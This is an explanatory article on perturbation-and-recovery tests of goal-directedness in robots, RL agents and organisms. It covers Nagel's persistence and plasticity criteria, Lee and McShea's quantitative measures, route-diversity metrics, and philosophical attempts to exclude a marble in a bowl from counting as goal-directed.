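# Perturbation-and-recovery tests of goal-directedness in robots and reinforcement-learning agents

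## What does a perturbation-and-recovery test look for?

A perturbation-and-recovery test provides evidence on whether a machine has a goal. The tester disturbs the machine while it is running, for example by pushing it or moving the object it is working on, and watches whether it still reaches the same end state by a different route. Roboticists apply such tests to walking robots and robot arms, and machine-learning researchers apply them to simulated agents. The reasoning is much older than either field. Nineteenth-century physiologists applied it to frogs and embryologists to sea urchins, and mid-twentieth-century philosophers of science reduced it to two criteria for goal-directed behaviour, persistence and plasticity.

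### The block and the bin

Suppose a robot arm, when undisturbed, picks up a block at one end of a table and drops it into a bin at the other. Several kinds of controller could produce this behavior. A replay runs through a stored list of timed joint angles, regardless of where the block is. A feedback controller uses a camera to measure the gap between gripper and block, and later between block and bin, and sends the motors whatever commands shrink that gap. A planner uses a model of the table to search for a sequence of movements that ends with the block in the bin, and searches again whenever the camera shows that something has changed.

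Suppose the tester shoves the arm sideways in mid-reach. All of these controllers will probably recover. The feedback controller measures a larger gap and closes it, and the planner computes a new path from the arm's new position. On most real arms the stored motion also recovers, because the motor in each joint has its own small feedback loop that drives the joint back to the angle on the list. So recovery from a push to the arm is poor evidence that anything in the system tracks the block.

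Moving the block is more informative. If the tester slides it twenty centimetres to the left before the gripper closes, a robot replaying the stored motion closes its gripper on air, moves it empty across the table and opens it over the bin on schedule. A robot using the feedback controller or the planner moves to the block's new position.

Now the tester stands a board upright between block and bin. The stored motion drives into it. A simple feedback controller does hardly better: the movement that most shrinks the gap to the bin points straight through the board, so the gripper presses against the board and stays there. The planner lifts the block over the top or takes it round the side. (A planner that searched only once, and then ran its plan blind, would fail like a replay on both the moved block and the board, so the label on the software settles nothing.)

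If engineers programmed a robot arm by hand, they could read its code instead of running the test. This is usually not possible with a learned controller. A policy is the learned rule that a robot or agent uses to turn what it observes into an action. In current systems, the rule is usually stored in the weights of a neural network, and it is hard to tell from the weights whether the rule is a replay, a feedback law or a search. Many policies come from reinforcement learning, in which a training program lets the agent try actions, scores the results with a number called reward, and adjusts the rule to make higher-scoring actions more likely.

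Moving the block shows the difference between what control engineers call open-loop and closed-loop control. Open-loop control issues actions without using current measurements. Closed-loop control, or feedback control, adjusts the action based on measured deviation from a reference value. The stored motion is open-loop with respect to the block and closed-loop with respect to the joint angles, so the terms are meaningful only when the quantity is specified.

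Two more terms, "attractor" and "basin of attraction", come from the mathematics of dynamical systems, and neither implies any purpose. An attractor is a state or repeating cycle toward which a system's motion settles, such as the block at rest in the bin or the steady stride of a walking robot. Its basin of attraction is the set of starting states from which the system settles there. A shove moves the arm to a new state, and if the arm recovers, that state is inside the basin. A board across the path instead changes the system itself, which can change the basin.

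### Filings, frogs and sea urchins

The psychologist William James drew the contrast behind the test in 1890. Iron filings fly to a magnet, but if someone lays a card over the poles, the filings press against the card and never pass round its edge. Romeo, separated from Juliet by a wall, climbs it. Similarly, air bubbles rising through water lodge under an upturned jar, whereas a frog swims back down, finds the rim and gets out. The filings and bubbles follow a fixed path and reach the end only by luck, while Romeo and the frog have a fixed end and can change their path to reach it. By this standard, the simple feedback controller that gets stuck against its board is closer to the filings than to Romeo.

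James was generalising from experiments in which physiologists put acid on the right knee of a headless frog. The frog wiped the acid off with its right foot, and after they amputated that foot, it often used the left one instead. Eduard Pflüger and George Henry Lewes reasoned that a mere trigger mechanism would have kept swinging the right stump. James acknowledged that the stump sometimes did this, so even this founding case gave mixed results. He took varied means to a fixed end as the mark of mind, which is a much larger claim than later users of the test have generally wanted to make, but he left open whether the frog experiments justified the physiologists' conclusions.

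According to the biologist von Bertalanffy (1968), in *General System Theory*, the embryologist Hans Driesch found that a normal sea urchin could develop from a whole egg, from either half of a divided egg, or from two fused eggs. Driesch thought this broke the laws of physics, and he inferred that a soul-like factor steered the embryo with the finished animal as its goal. Reaching the same end state by different paths is called equifinality, and von Bertalanffy argued that it requires no such factor. In a closed system, one isolated from its surroundings, the starting conditions fix the final state. For example, different starting concentrations in a sealed vessel give different final concentrations. An organism is an open system because matter flows in and out of it, and von Bertalanffy argued that any open system that settles to a steady state must be able to reach it from different starting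 conditions.

Driesch drew a bad inference from a sound observation, as does anyone who watches a robot recover and concludes that it foresees the result. Von Bertalanffy also made a doubtful distinction. *Equifinality*, a reference entry on systems theory from Principia Cybernetica Web, reports that he thought equifinality separated organisms from physical devices, and adds that computer models have since blurred the distinction.

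### Negative feedback and Nagel's two criteria

The step to machines came out of wartime engineering. Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow had tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The project was not a success, but according to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, it led Wiener to think about purpose in terms of negative feedback. He and Bigelow developed the idea in a short essay with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) counted behaviour as purposeful if an observer may interpret it as aiming at a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object reaches a definite relation, in time or space, to some other object or event. A target-seeking torpedo meets this definition, but a clock does not, because its orderly movement has no final condition. In negative feedback,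 the error between the object and its goal controls what the object does next, and signals from the goal reduce any output that would overshoot.

One of their examples matters a good deal for testing robots. A snake strikes at a frog so fast that no signal from the eye could correct the strike once it has begun. A robot arm could work the same way, taking one photograph of the table and then reaching without another look. If the tester moves the block before the photograph, the arm copes perfectly; if the tester moves it a moment later, the arm misses. A result therefore means little without the timing of the disturbance. (The essay is slightly slippery here. It files the snake's strike under purposeful behaviour without feedback, and in the same passage suggests that all purposeful behaviour requires feedback, on the ground that some signal from the goal must arrive at some time.)

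Feedback can also cause a machine to miss its target. Rosenblueth and his co-authors described a machine that steers toward a moving light and overshoots. Each overshoot triggers a stronger correction the other way, so the machine swings in wider and wider arcs until it misses the light altogether. A test that scored only arrivals would not distinguish this machine from one that never steered toward the light.

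The marine biologist E. S. Russell listed the outward signs of goal-directed activity in a 1945 book, one chapter of which is available in abridged form as Russell (2018), *Goal-Directed Activity in Life*. Action normally stops when the goal is reached. If the goal isn't reached, action usually continues, possibly by a different method. The end state varies less than the way of reaching it. Russell's examples include a dung beetle that loses both hind legs and goes on pushing its ball with its middle legs and the stumps, and an overturned beetle that stops struggling as soon as someone gives it something to cling to. The overturned beetle suggests a similar check for the robot arm, in which someone puts the block in the bin by hand and sees whether the arm stops. An arm that was only replaying recorded movements would carry on.

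According to *Operationalizing Goal Directedness* (Lee and McShea, 2020), Gerd Sommerhoff argued in 1950 that a goal-directed system must modify its behaviour with respect to its target, and Richard Braithwaite proposed in 1953 that what distinguishes such a system is that it moves toward its goal under a variety of circumstances. The philosopher of science Ernest Nagel then combined both ideas in an account based on persistence and plasticity. Persistence is the tendency to resume movement toward the end state after a deflection, and plasticity is the ability to reach the same end state from different starting points or by different routes. In Lee and McShea's example, a homing torpedo shows persistence if it turns back toward the target ship after the noise of passing whales draws it off course. It shows plasticity if it finds the ship from a launch point to the south as well as from one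 to the west.

Nagel meant the account to cover living bodies as well as weapons. His example, which Okasha (2022) discusses in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, was how the human body keeps the water content of its blood at 90 per cent. He added a third, rather obscure condition to exclude cases like a marble rolling to the bottom of a bowl.

For the arm, a shove in mid-reach tests persistence, and a new starting place for the block tests plasticity. The board tests both. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, adds that something counts as a disturbance only if it would have prevented the outcome without a compensating change, so a nudge tests neither property if the arm would have delivered the block without compensating.

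Researchers still disagree about what a goal is, despite Nagel's criteria. Hill, Oderberg and colleagues (2025), in *Mistakes in action*, cite a recent survey that found no consensus on what "goal-directedness" means in biology, and they base their own account on correctness and error. But the core of the test recurs in new theories. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, treat goals as transient attractors but still require a goal-directed system to compensate for perturbations or switch to another strategy.

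### Running a test

In practice the procedure goes roughly like this.

1. The tester names a candidate end state in advance, with a tolerance and a deadline: the block at rest inside the bin within sixty seconds, for example. Someone who waits to see where things end up can call any resting place a goal.
2. The arm runs undisturbed, many times. These baseline runs give its ordinary failure rate and the ordinary spread of its routes. If it drops one block in five with nobody touching it, a single drop after a push means very little.
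3. The tester perturbs the arm, the block or the path, preferably one at a time, and notes the size, direction and moment of the change.
4. Cameras or joint sensors record where the block ends up and how it got there.
5. The tester repeats all this with other perturbations, in other directions and at other moments, and makes them larger until the arm begins to fail. For shoves and displacements, the failures trace the edge of the basin of attraction.

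A single recovery is weak evidence of goal-directedness, partly because it could happen by chance. Lee and McShea point out that something moving at random will head toward the goal some of the time, and that on a line or an open plane a random walk will eventually reach it. They therefore count only the tendency to approach the goal beyond what chance would produce, and they estimate it from many trajectories. The deadline in the first step also helps, because it excludes random walks that take too long to reach the goal.

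A single recovery also fits too many goals to show which one the system has. Tugby borrows an example from the philosopher Israel Scheffler, in which a cat crouches at a mousehole and nothing comes out. The crouch is equally consistent with trying to catch a mouse and trying to catch a bird. Tugby is concerned with systems that never reach their goals, but a single success leaves some of the same ambiguity. If the arm picks up the displaced block and drops it in the bin, the goal might be to get the block into the bin or to get it to the spot on the table where the bin happens to stand. Moving the bin would distinguish these goals, but shoving the arm again would not.

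The route matters because a robot can reach the right end state without compensating for the perturbation. Suppose the gripper's jaws open ten centimetres, the block is four centimetres wide, and the tester slides it two centimetres to one side. A robot replaying a stored motion will still pick up the block and deliver it. A tester who scores only end states will record a recovery, even though the gripper's logged path is the same as in every baseline run.

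Animals show why it is also worth recording how the route changes. A pair of sparrows nested in the gutter of Russell's house and built another nest in the same place each time someone cleared the old one away, persisting with hardly any variation. Russell compared them with the single-celled *Stentor*, which responds to a stream of irritating particles by bending away, then reversing the current it makes with its cilia, then contracting into its tube, and finally breaking loose and swimming off. The reversal sometimes comes before the bending, which counts against a fixed sequence that runs until the irritation stops.

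Even a tester who does all of this faces the difficulty that stable physical systems also return to the same state after a perturbation. A marble dropped into a round-bottomed bowl, an example from Psych Web's *Equifinality*, follows a different path each time but settles on the same spot, and it has no sensor or motor.

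## How are return and variety of route measured?

Nagel's two criteria, persistence and plasticity, lend themselves to yes-or-no judgments. Lee and McShea turned each into a number that a tester can compute from logged positions. They demonstrated the measures on living things but suggest that testers could also use them to compare successive generations of floor-sweeping robots.

### Persistence as a bias toward the goal

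To compute persistence, the tester chops each recorded path into moves, for example one every half second, and counts how many of them end nearer the goal than they began. The formula is

P = (G/N − R) / (1 − R)

where G is the number of moves toward the goal, N is the number of all moves, and R is the share of moves that would go toward the goal by chance. Something that moves at random scores about 0, and something that never moves away from the goal scores 1. On an open line half of all random moves go the right way, so R is 0.5 and the formula reduces to 2G/N − 1.

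R depends on position. Suppose a small wheeled robot moves one step at a time along the lines of a square grid with walls round the outside, and its goal is a charging dock somewhere in the interior. The tester finds that 9 of every 12 moves go toward the dock. What that is worth depends on where the robot was:

| Robot's position | Moves available | Moves toward the dock | R | P if 9 of 12 moves go toward the dock |
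|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the interior, on the same grid line as the dock | 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| Against a wall, dock straight out from it | 3 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.63 |
| In the interior, dock off at a diagonal | 4 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Against a wall, dock out and to one side | 3 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| In a corner | 2 | 2 | 1.00 | undefined |

In the corner, both available moves lead toward the dock, so all 12 would go that way whether or not the robot had a goal. The formula then becomes zero divided by zero.

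What the system can sense also varies with position. Lee and McShea imagine a blindfolded person in a field who can smell a pizza from up to ten metres away. Averaging over the whole field would mix moves strongly biased towards the pizza, made within that range, with unbiased moves made further away, so they compute P separately for each ring-shaped band of distance from the pizza.

The formula has no term for a perturbation. Lee and McShea treat a perturbation as something that puts the system in a new place, and persistence as the system's bias toward the goal from there. Neither of their demonstrations included a deliberate perturbation. Someone testing a robot can still use P by counting only the moves after a push, but P will not show how far the push knocked the robot off course or how long the robot took to recover.

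Cool, Hartl and colleagues (2026), in *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent*, measured both in Lenia, a simulation in which patterns of active cells travel across a grid. They disturbed the patterns by hiding patches of the grid from the rule that updates the cells. Beforehand they took 5,400 snapshots of each undisturbed pattern to see how much its shape normally varied. A pattern counted as recovered once its shape, averaged over five frames, was back within that range. They logged the number of frames this took, the worst distortion on the way, and the change in heading. Large changes of heading occurred only in slow, badly distorted recoveries, which a plain count of recoveries would have missed. (For walking robots, testers also record how hard a push the robot can survive.)

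### Plasticity as directness

Plasticity can't simply mean reaching the goal from many starting points, since a random walk would pass. Lee and McShea instead ask how much further a system travels when it starts further away. The tester groups the runs by starting distance, takes the median path length in each group, and fits a straight line through the origin. If S is the slope of that line, plasticity is

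Q = 1/S

Suppose the robot starts 2, 4 and 6 metres from its dock and its median paths are 3, 6 and 9 metres long. The slope is 1.5 and Q is 0.67. A robot that always drives straight to the dock has a slope of 1 and a Q of 1. (They use medians because a path can't be shorter than the starting distance but can be almost any amount longer, so a few long wanders would distort an average.)

P and Q can differ widely for the same robot, because P counts moves without regard to their length. A robot that zigzags, so that every 10-centimetre step brings it 1 centimetre nearer the dock, never moves away from the dock, so its P is 1. But it travels ten times the necessary distance, so its Q is 0.1. Another robot repeatedly takes nine random steps of a millimetre each and then drives a metre straight toward the dock. In open space, about 55 per cent of its moves go toward the dock, so its P is about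 0.1, while its Q is close to 1. Lee and McShea describe two people who differ in much the same way, and conclude that goal-directedness may combine at least two partly independent things.

### A bacterium and a fingertip

For their first demonstration, Lee and McShea analysed recordings of *E. coli* in a narrow channel where the concentration of an attractive chemical rose steadily toward one end. *E. coli* alternates between swimming straight and tumbling into a random new direction. Straight runs toward higher concentrations last longer, so the bacteria drift up the gradient.

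The analysis used each bacterium's position at half-second intervals and set R at 0.5 because nothing blocked movement along the channel. P was around 0.04 in most of the channel, so about 52 of every 100 moves went up the gradient. A bias this small is detectable only because most bands of the channel had about 25,000 moves each.

To measure plasticity, Lee and McShea drew two finish lines at arbitrary places. The slope was 1.401 for the first line, giving a Q of 0.714, and 1.994 for the second, further up the gradient, giving a Q of 0.502. They take the difference as a sign that plasticity varies with the concentration of the chemical. But they counted only bacteria that reached the line while the camera was tracking them. Lee and McShea see no reason to think this biased the slope, but it probably did. A wandering bacterium is less likely to finish in time if it starts far away, so the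 longest paths are missing mostly from the far groups, which lowers the slope and raises Q.

In the second demonstration, one person searched for a heat source hidden under a metal plate marked with a 17-by-9 grid. The person started at the centre and moved one finger along the grid lines until it reached the source. The person did this 40 times, with the source in different places. Within twelve grid units of the source (each about 2.5 centimetres), P ranged from 0.08 to 0.47. It was highest within about four units, the average distance at which the person first felt warmth. Further out it mostly stayed above zero, probably because the person steered away from the edges and toward unexplored parts of the plate, and R did not allow for this. The most distant bands held too few moves to be reliable. One had a P of −0.24 from ten moves, and another had a P of 1 from two. The slope for path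 length was 5.673, so Q was 0.176.

On these figures the person was more persistent than the bacteria and much less plastic. Lee and McShea refuse to rank them because goal-directedness, like biological fitness, depends on both the organism and its surroundings, and here both differed. The person had to search without any signal for much of the way, whereas the bacteria were in the gradient throughout. Two robots tested in different rooms would be hard to compare for the same reason. The person and the bacteria were also scored differently. The analysis ignored the bacteria's sideways movement, but every sideways step of the finger lengthened its path. A heat source three units across and four units up is five units away in a straight line but at least seven along the grid, so even a perfect searcher would have scored below 1.

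### Counting routes

Q rewards direct paths, so it is a poor measure of how many different routes a system can take. In the example of the arm, the block and the bin, if a board across the way adds 40 centimetres to every trip the planner makes, its paths from 50, 100 and 150 centimetres away are 90, 140 and 190 centimetres long, and its Q falls from 1 to 0.74. The simple feedback controller gets stuck against the board, so it has no completed paths to measure. If the tester computes the controller's Q from the runs without a board, it scores 1. The planner then scores lower because it goes round the board, which is the behaviour James admired in the frog, so Q is misleading unless the tester reports the success rate with it.

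A robot test therefore needs a separate measure of variety. One comes from imitation learning, in which a policy learns by copying human demonstrations. Jia, Blessing and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Diverse Behaviors*, list the distinct ways of doing a task, run the policy many times, and compute what they call behaviour entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log_K pᵢ

Here K is the number of routes on the list and pᵢ is the share of runs that used route i. With four routes, a policy that always takes the same one scores 0, one that divides its runs equally between two scores 0.5, and one that uses all four equally scores 1.

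In one simulated task, a robot arm has to reach a finish line without touching any of six obstacles, and there are 24 ways through. A policy that chose its actions without randomness succeeded in 83 per cent of runs, with an entropy of 0. A diffusion policy, which produces each action by gradually removing noise from random numbers, succeeded in 93 per cent, with an entropy of 0.90. The two would have looked similar if only success rate had been measured.

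When the starting position varies, a policy could score highly on entropy even if it always takes the same route from any given start, because its route could differ between starts. Jia and colleagues therefore also compute the entropy separately for each starting state and average the results.

Variety of route is relevant to equifinality only among runs that succeed. In *Gaussian Distillation of Flow Policies*, Saied, Vernade and colleagues (2026) tested a vision-language-action model, a policy that maps camera images and a written instruction to robot actions. They ran it 32 times from an identical start in each of six simulated kitchen scenes and recorded which object it moved first. In one dishwasher-loading scene, it moved the cup first 19 times and the bowl first 13 times, but it never completed the task. In a scene with leftovers, it succeeded nine times, always moving the objects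 in the same order. Across all six scenes, 12 of the 192 runs succeeded.

Even successes by varied routes can come from noise. Saied and colleagues built a toy example in which a point moves across a plane under a fixed rule plus small random nudges. The rule magnifies slight sideways drifts at first and later draws the paths back together. All 128 runs began at the same spot and split into two streams that passed on either side of an obstacle on the way to a common goal. The rule's only input was the point's position, with no measurement of the obstacle.

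A robot that tossed a coin to choose between two stored motions would also have a high entropy. A planner that always took the shortest path would have an entropy of zero, even though it might easily find another way if the tester blocked that path. In a perturbation test, the tester should therefore find the robot's usual route in the baseline runs, block it, and see whether the robot arrives by another. Repeating this with different blockages gives a count of successful routes that is harder to inflate by choosing at random.

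Some paths vary too smoothly to be sorted into a list of routes, but a tester can still measure how much they differ. If the measure is simply how widely the paths spread across the workspace, identical straight reaches toward blocks in different places look diverse. In *Geometric Entropy*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026) therefore resample each path to 50 evenly spaced points, shift it so that it ends at the origin, rotate it to match the target's orientation, and divide by the distance from start to end. Their score combines the number of independent ways in which the resulting shapes differ with the size of the differences. In a cube-stacking task, it was 2.90 for near-identical descents, 3.00 for wide curves from one direction, and 3.67 for equally wide curves from all directions. Luo and colleagues applied the score to training demonstrations, where it settled after 50 to 100 paths. A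 tester could run the same calculation on a robot's own successful paths.

### Same hand position, different joints

A robot can also vary how its joints move without changing the path of its hand. Most people can hold a fingertip still while moving their elbow, because the arm has more joints than it needs to place the finger. In *Adjustments in end-effector trajectory and underlying joint angle synergies*, researchers tracked nine joint angles and split their variation into a part that moves the fingertip and a part that does not. If most of the variation leaves the fingertip in place, the joints are compensating for one another.

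*Unpredictable elbow joint perturbation during reaching results in multijoint motor equivalence* (Mattos, Latash and colleagues, 2011) combined this idea with a perturbation. People pointed at targets while an elastic band sometimes pulled unpredictably on the elbow. The pull changed the joint angles, but it displaced the hand less than a change of that size normally would. The effect was present from the start of the reach, and in the later part it was larger with a stiffer band. According to the model in *A process account of the uncontrolled manifold structure of joint space variance*, this kind of compensation requires a motor command that changes with the sensed position of the joints.

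On a robot, the same result may not come from the learned policy. Many policies output only a desired gripper movement, and conventional software calculates the joint angles. That software could compensate at the elbow regardless of what the policy was doing.

A related measure compares the variety of actions with the variety of results. In *Skilled motor control implies a low entropy of states* (Catenacci Volpi, Greaves and colleagues, 2021), 36 people balanced simulated pendulums of eight lengths. Better balancing went with less varied pendulum states (a rank correlation of −0.98) and with more varied key presses in any given state (0.94). These figures pool easy and hard pendulums, so some of the correlation may reflect difficulty instead of skill. A bigger problem for robots is that a good feedback controller may always apply the same force in the same state, so its actions would have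 no variety by this measure, however well it balances.

### What the tester has to know first

P and Q both assume that the tester already knows the goal. Lee and McShea also require the goal to be stationary and to attract the agent, so the measures do not cover a rabbit running from a fox. Other methods relax the need to know the goal only slightly. The measure in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) can score behaviour against a class of candidate goals, but someone still has to choose the class. *Employing a single trial motor equivalent analysis* points out that analyses of joint variation also require the researcher to pick a variable first and assume that it is the goal.

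The mechanism must be stable as well. A reinforcement-learning agent that is still training between runs breaks this assumption, because its early and late runs come from different policies. Lee and McShea also assume that runs are independent, that the tester knows where the boundaries are, and that the surroundings do not change dramatically during a run. Perturbation tests conflict with the last assumption, since sliding the block in mid-reach is such a change. The tester can avoid this problem by splitting the log at the moment of the slide and treating the rest as a new run, with a new goal position and starting distance.

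Lee and McShea give no value of P or Q above which a system counts as goal-directed. They regard goal-directedness as a matter of degree and leave open whether anyone will ever find a threshold. High scores on both would not be enough to show that a system is goal-directed, because a marble rolling slowly through honey to the bottom of a bowl would score close to 1 on each.

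## Why does a marble in a bowl pass, and can a definition exclude it?

A marble returns to the bottom of a bowl because the sloping side pushes it back and friction takes away its energy. Suppose it rolls along a line through the lowest point, and let x be its position measured from that point, positive on one side and negative on the other. Near the bottom, almost any smooth bowl has the shape of a shallow parabola, so the force pushing the marble back is proportional to x. Friction opposes the motion with a force roughly proportional to speed. Newton's second law then gives

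m·x″ + c·x′ + k·x = 0

where m is the marble's mass, x′ its velocity, x″ its acceleration, c the strength of the friction and k the strength of the push back toward the bottom. If the bottom of the bowl curves like a circle of radius r, k is mg/r, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. (A rolling marble also has to spin, which has the same effect as making m in the first term 40 per cent larger.)

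To see why the marble must end up at the bottom, add its energy of motion to the energy it has from its height:

E = ½m(x′)² + ½k·x²

The equation of motion implies that E changes at the rate −c(x′)². This is negative whenever the marble is moving, so the marble loses energy until it stops. It can stay at rest only at the bottom, x = 0, because anywhere else the slope would set it rolling again.

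The marble returns to the bottom after any shove too weak to carry it over the rim, because a shove changes its position or velocity but not its equation of motion. It also reaches the bottom from any starting point in the bowl, so it meets both of Nagel's criteria, persistence and plasticity. It arguably even makes the compensating changes that Tugby requires, because the force back toward the bottom doubles if the tester pushes it twice as far up the side.

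### The marble's scores

The marble's scores on Lee and McShea's two measures, P and Q, depend on friction through the damping ratio, ζ = c / (2√(km)). If ζ is 1 or more, as it would be in honey, a marble released at any distance from the bottom creeps down without crossing it. Every move ends nearer the bottom and every path is as short as possible, so P and Q are both 1. For the *E. coli* that Lee and McShea analysed, P was around 0.04 and Q was at most 0.71.

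If ζ is below 1, the marble overshoots and swings from side to side. Each swing reaches a fixed fraction ρ of the previous swing's distance from the bottom, where ρ = exp(−πζ/√(1 − ζ²)). A marble released at distance A travels A(1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ) in total before it comes to rest, so Q = (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ). The marble spends slightly more time moving toward the bottom than away from it, and if the tester logs its position often enough, P = (2/π)·arcsin ζ.

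| Damping ratio ζ | P | Q, if the path ends when the marble rests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.72 |
| 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.08 |

The marble outscores the bacteria on both measures at a damping ratio of 0.5 and scores below them on both at 0.05, with the same bowl, marble and end state. Thinning the honey lowers the marble's scores, but nobody would say that it gives the marble less of a goal.

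The scores also depend on when the tester stops recording and how often they record the position. In Lee and McShea's demonstrations, a path ended when the bacterium reached the finish line or the finger reached the heat source. Under that rule, the marble's path ends when it first crosses the bottom, so its Q is 1 no matter how long it swings afterwards. If the tester records the position only once per half-swing, each reading is nearer the bottom than the last, so P is also 1, even with a damping ratio of 0.05.

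This doesn't refute the measures, because Lee and McShea intended them for systems that people already agree are goal-directed. But something else has to exclude the marble before the measures are applied.

### Nagel's independence condition

The philosopher Mark Bedau named this difficulty the equilibrium problem. His *Goal-directed systems and the good* (1992) uses "equilibrium system" for anything that tends toward a steady state, either rest or a regular cycle. Some equilibrium systems are goal-directed, such as the one that regulates the water content of the blood, but pendulums and marbles in bowls are not. The problem is to find a condition that excludes the marble without also excluding the system that regulates blood water.

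Nagel's answer was to require that the variables governing a goal-directed system be independent, meaning that, within limits, any value of one is compatible with any value of the others at the same moment. The marble does not meet this requirement because, when it is two centimetres from the bottom, the laws of mechanics allow only one value for the force back toward the bottom. When someone drinks a glass of water, the body's organisation, rather than a law of nature, determines how fast their kidneys work.

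Whether two variables count as independent depends on which laws people know. Nagel accepted this, according to Suppes (2012), in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures Teleology Revisited*. In 1961 Nagel had already observed that scientists sometimes reclassify a system as their physics improves. Before Newton, people who believed that each kind of body had a natural place thought falling stones and rising smoke were goal-directed, and they would presumably have said the same of the marble. Nagel left open whether the distinction always has an objective basis.

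### Six ways of stating it

It isn't clear which variables Nagel meant. Bedau tried six versions of the condition and rejected all of them. He was probably right to reject them, although several of his counterexamples need correcting.

The simplest version requires at least two independent variables of any kind. Bedau's counterexamples are a pendulum on a rubber band, whose length changes with the temperature, and a pendulum hanging from a balloon, which is subject to slightly weaker gravity as the balloon rises. Temperature and altitude vary independently of the other influences on the bob, so both pendulums qualify, yet neither seems any more goal-directed than an ordinary one. These counterexamples work, but they may be unnecessary. A marble one centimetre from the bottom of the bowl can be moving at any speed in either direction, so its position and velocity are independent. If they count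 as governing variables, the plain marble already qualifies.

A defender could reply that temperature and altitude have nothing to do with what brings the bob back, and require two independent *restoring* forces instead. Bedau then puts a magnet under a pendulum with a steel bob, so that gravity and magnetism both pull the bob back. This example is less convincing because the bob's position determines both forces, so each can be calculated from the other and they are not independent in Nagel's sense. An electromagnet with a randomly varying current would avoid this problem. But the blood system has the same weakness as the original magnet, since on Bedau's description the kidneys and muscles both respond to the concentration of water in the blood, so excluding the pendulum because of its shared cause would also exclude the blood system.

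Gravity and the magnet don't work together, so perhaps the restoring variables must also be coordinated. Lee and McShea read Nagel in a similar way. They say he excludes the ball in a bowl because it has no internal mechanism whose parts respond to each other. Bedau objects that requiring coordination wrongly excludes the blood. In his example, the kidneys remove water from the blood and the muscles release water into it, and neither responds to the other. He acknowledges that this simplifies the biology. In a real body, the brain monitors the blood's concentration and adjusts both thirst and, through a hormone, the kidneys, which looks much like coordination.

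The Watt governor is a better counterexample. It is a pair of weighted arms that spread as a steam engine speeds up and partly close its steam valve. Nagel counted an engine with a governor as goal-directed, but it has only one restoring variable, the flow of steam. Any version of the definition that requires two restoring variables excludes such an engine, whether or not the variables must be coordinated.

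Another version requires the deflecting forces to be independent of the restoring forces. Bedau replies that the two balance each other in any goal-directed system that is working properly, so the requirement would exclude most of the systems that Nagel wanted to keep. But he mistakenly describes the forces on a pendulum as equal and opposite at every moment, which would leave no net force to bring the bob back. They balance only when something like a steady wind holds the bob to one side. A sudden gust can have any strength wherever the bob is, so at that moment the forces are independent and the pendulum meets the requirement. Over a longer period, a steady disturbance produces a matching response in both the pendulum and the blood. The requirement therefore fails to separate the two on either timescale.

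After criticism from the philosopher Andrew Woodfield, Nagel revised his condition to allow any balance that the system itself brings about. When a governor is disconnected from its engine, any spread of the arms is compatible with any engine speed, so the connection between them came from the way the machine was put together. Nagel thought the marble was different because its connection comes straight from the laws of nature. Bedau's counterexample is to shatter the bowl. The marble then stops returning, so its return also depended on how the system was put together. A defender could answer that the disconnected governor still has arms that spread, whereas the broken bowl no longer supplies a restoring force that could be independent of anything. This answer doesn't work for a ball attached to a spring. If someone unhooks the spring, the ball can be in any position while the spring is at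 any length, as with the governor. The ball on its spring therefore meets Nagel's revised condition, although it is no more goal-directed than the marble.

The last version excludes systems in which the causal connection between deflection and restoration is simple and direct. Bedau's answer is a contraption in a gravity-free chamber, with two coupled pendulums, an electromagnet powered by a distant waterfall, and a rubber band whose length depends on the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge. The waterfall and the bridge affect how strongly things pull on the bob, but the connection between the bob's displacement and the magnet's pull is still direct. A ball that pushes against a long chain of springs and levers would be a better example, since the push passes through every link before it comes back. The condition also excludes too much. In a toilet cistern, a float rises with the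 water and closes the inlet valve through a single lever. Engineers count this as feedback control, even though the causal connection is about as simple and direct as possible.

### Is feedback the missing condition?

Bedau infers from these failures that a system's internal causes never determine whether it is goal-directed. The failure of six conditions is not enough to establish this. He refers to another paper for a general argument, and he mentions only in a note that definitions based on internal mechanisms, such as negative feedback, face similar problems.

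One such definition does better than his six by requiring that the deviation from some value control a separate supply of energy or material. A governor, a thermostat and a float valve all meet this requirement. The definition excludes a marble and a ball on a spring because they have no such supply. The ball returns using only the energy that the push put into the spring. The definition also excludes the pendulum contraption because the position of the bob doesn't control its supply, the waterfall.

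Unfortunately, this definition also includes the sun. If the sun's core gets slightly too hot, it expands and cools, and nuclear fusion slows down. If it gets too cool, it contracts and heats up, and fusion speeds up. The deviation controls the release of energy, and the core returns to a steady state, but few people would say that the sun has a goal.

Requiring feedback also seems to exclude some real goals. Lee and McShea describe Israel Scheffler's objection that people have searched for the philosopher's stone, and no signal from the stone can have corrected their course because it doesn't exist. Okasha concludes that no systems definition meets all three requirements: excluding the marble, picking out a single goal for each process, and allowing for goals that are never reached. He suspects the underlying problem is that behaviour alone is compatible with too many goals.

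### Programs and representations

The biologist Ernst Mayr excluded the marble by asking what controls the process. He called processes "teleomatic" if they reach an end point only because of physical laws. In an interview on Web of Stories, he gave the examples of a stone that falls to the floor when he opens his hand and a piece of red-hot iron that cools to room temperature. A "teleonomic" process follows a program. Okasha explains that Mayr mainly meant instructions that natural selection has written into DNA, although he also allowed for "open" programs that learning can modify. Mayr thought that negative feedback makes such a process more precise but isn't what makes it goal-directed.

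Nagel objected that some programmed processes have no goal. His example, which Suppes reports, is the knee-jerk reflex, which a program controls but which has no persistence. According to Okasha, Nagel's main objection was that people can't observe the program, so they must be judging goal-directedness by behaviour. Okasha answers that this confuses what makes a process goal-directed with how people find out that it is. That seems right, but Okasha himself objects that the genome is not much like a fixed set of instructions, because what a gene does often depends on conditions outside it.

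Hill and colleagues object to building any particular mechanism into the definition of goal-directedness. In some species of bird a genetic program directs the song, and in others the young birds learn it. If the definition required a genetic program, it would settle a question that biologists ought to investigate.

The main problem with applying Mayr's test to robots is that it is too easy to pass. The test excludes the marble, but it would not distinguish an arm that replays a stored motion from one that plans, because the replaying arm is also literally following a program.

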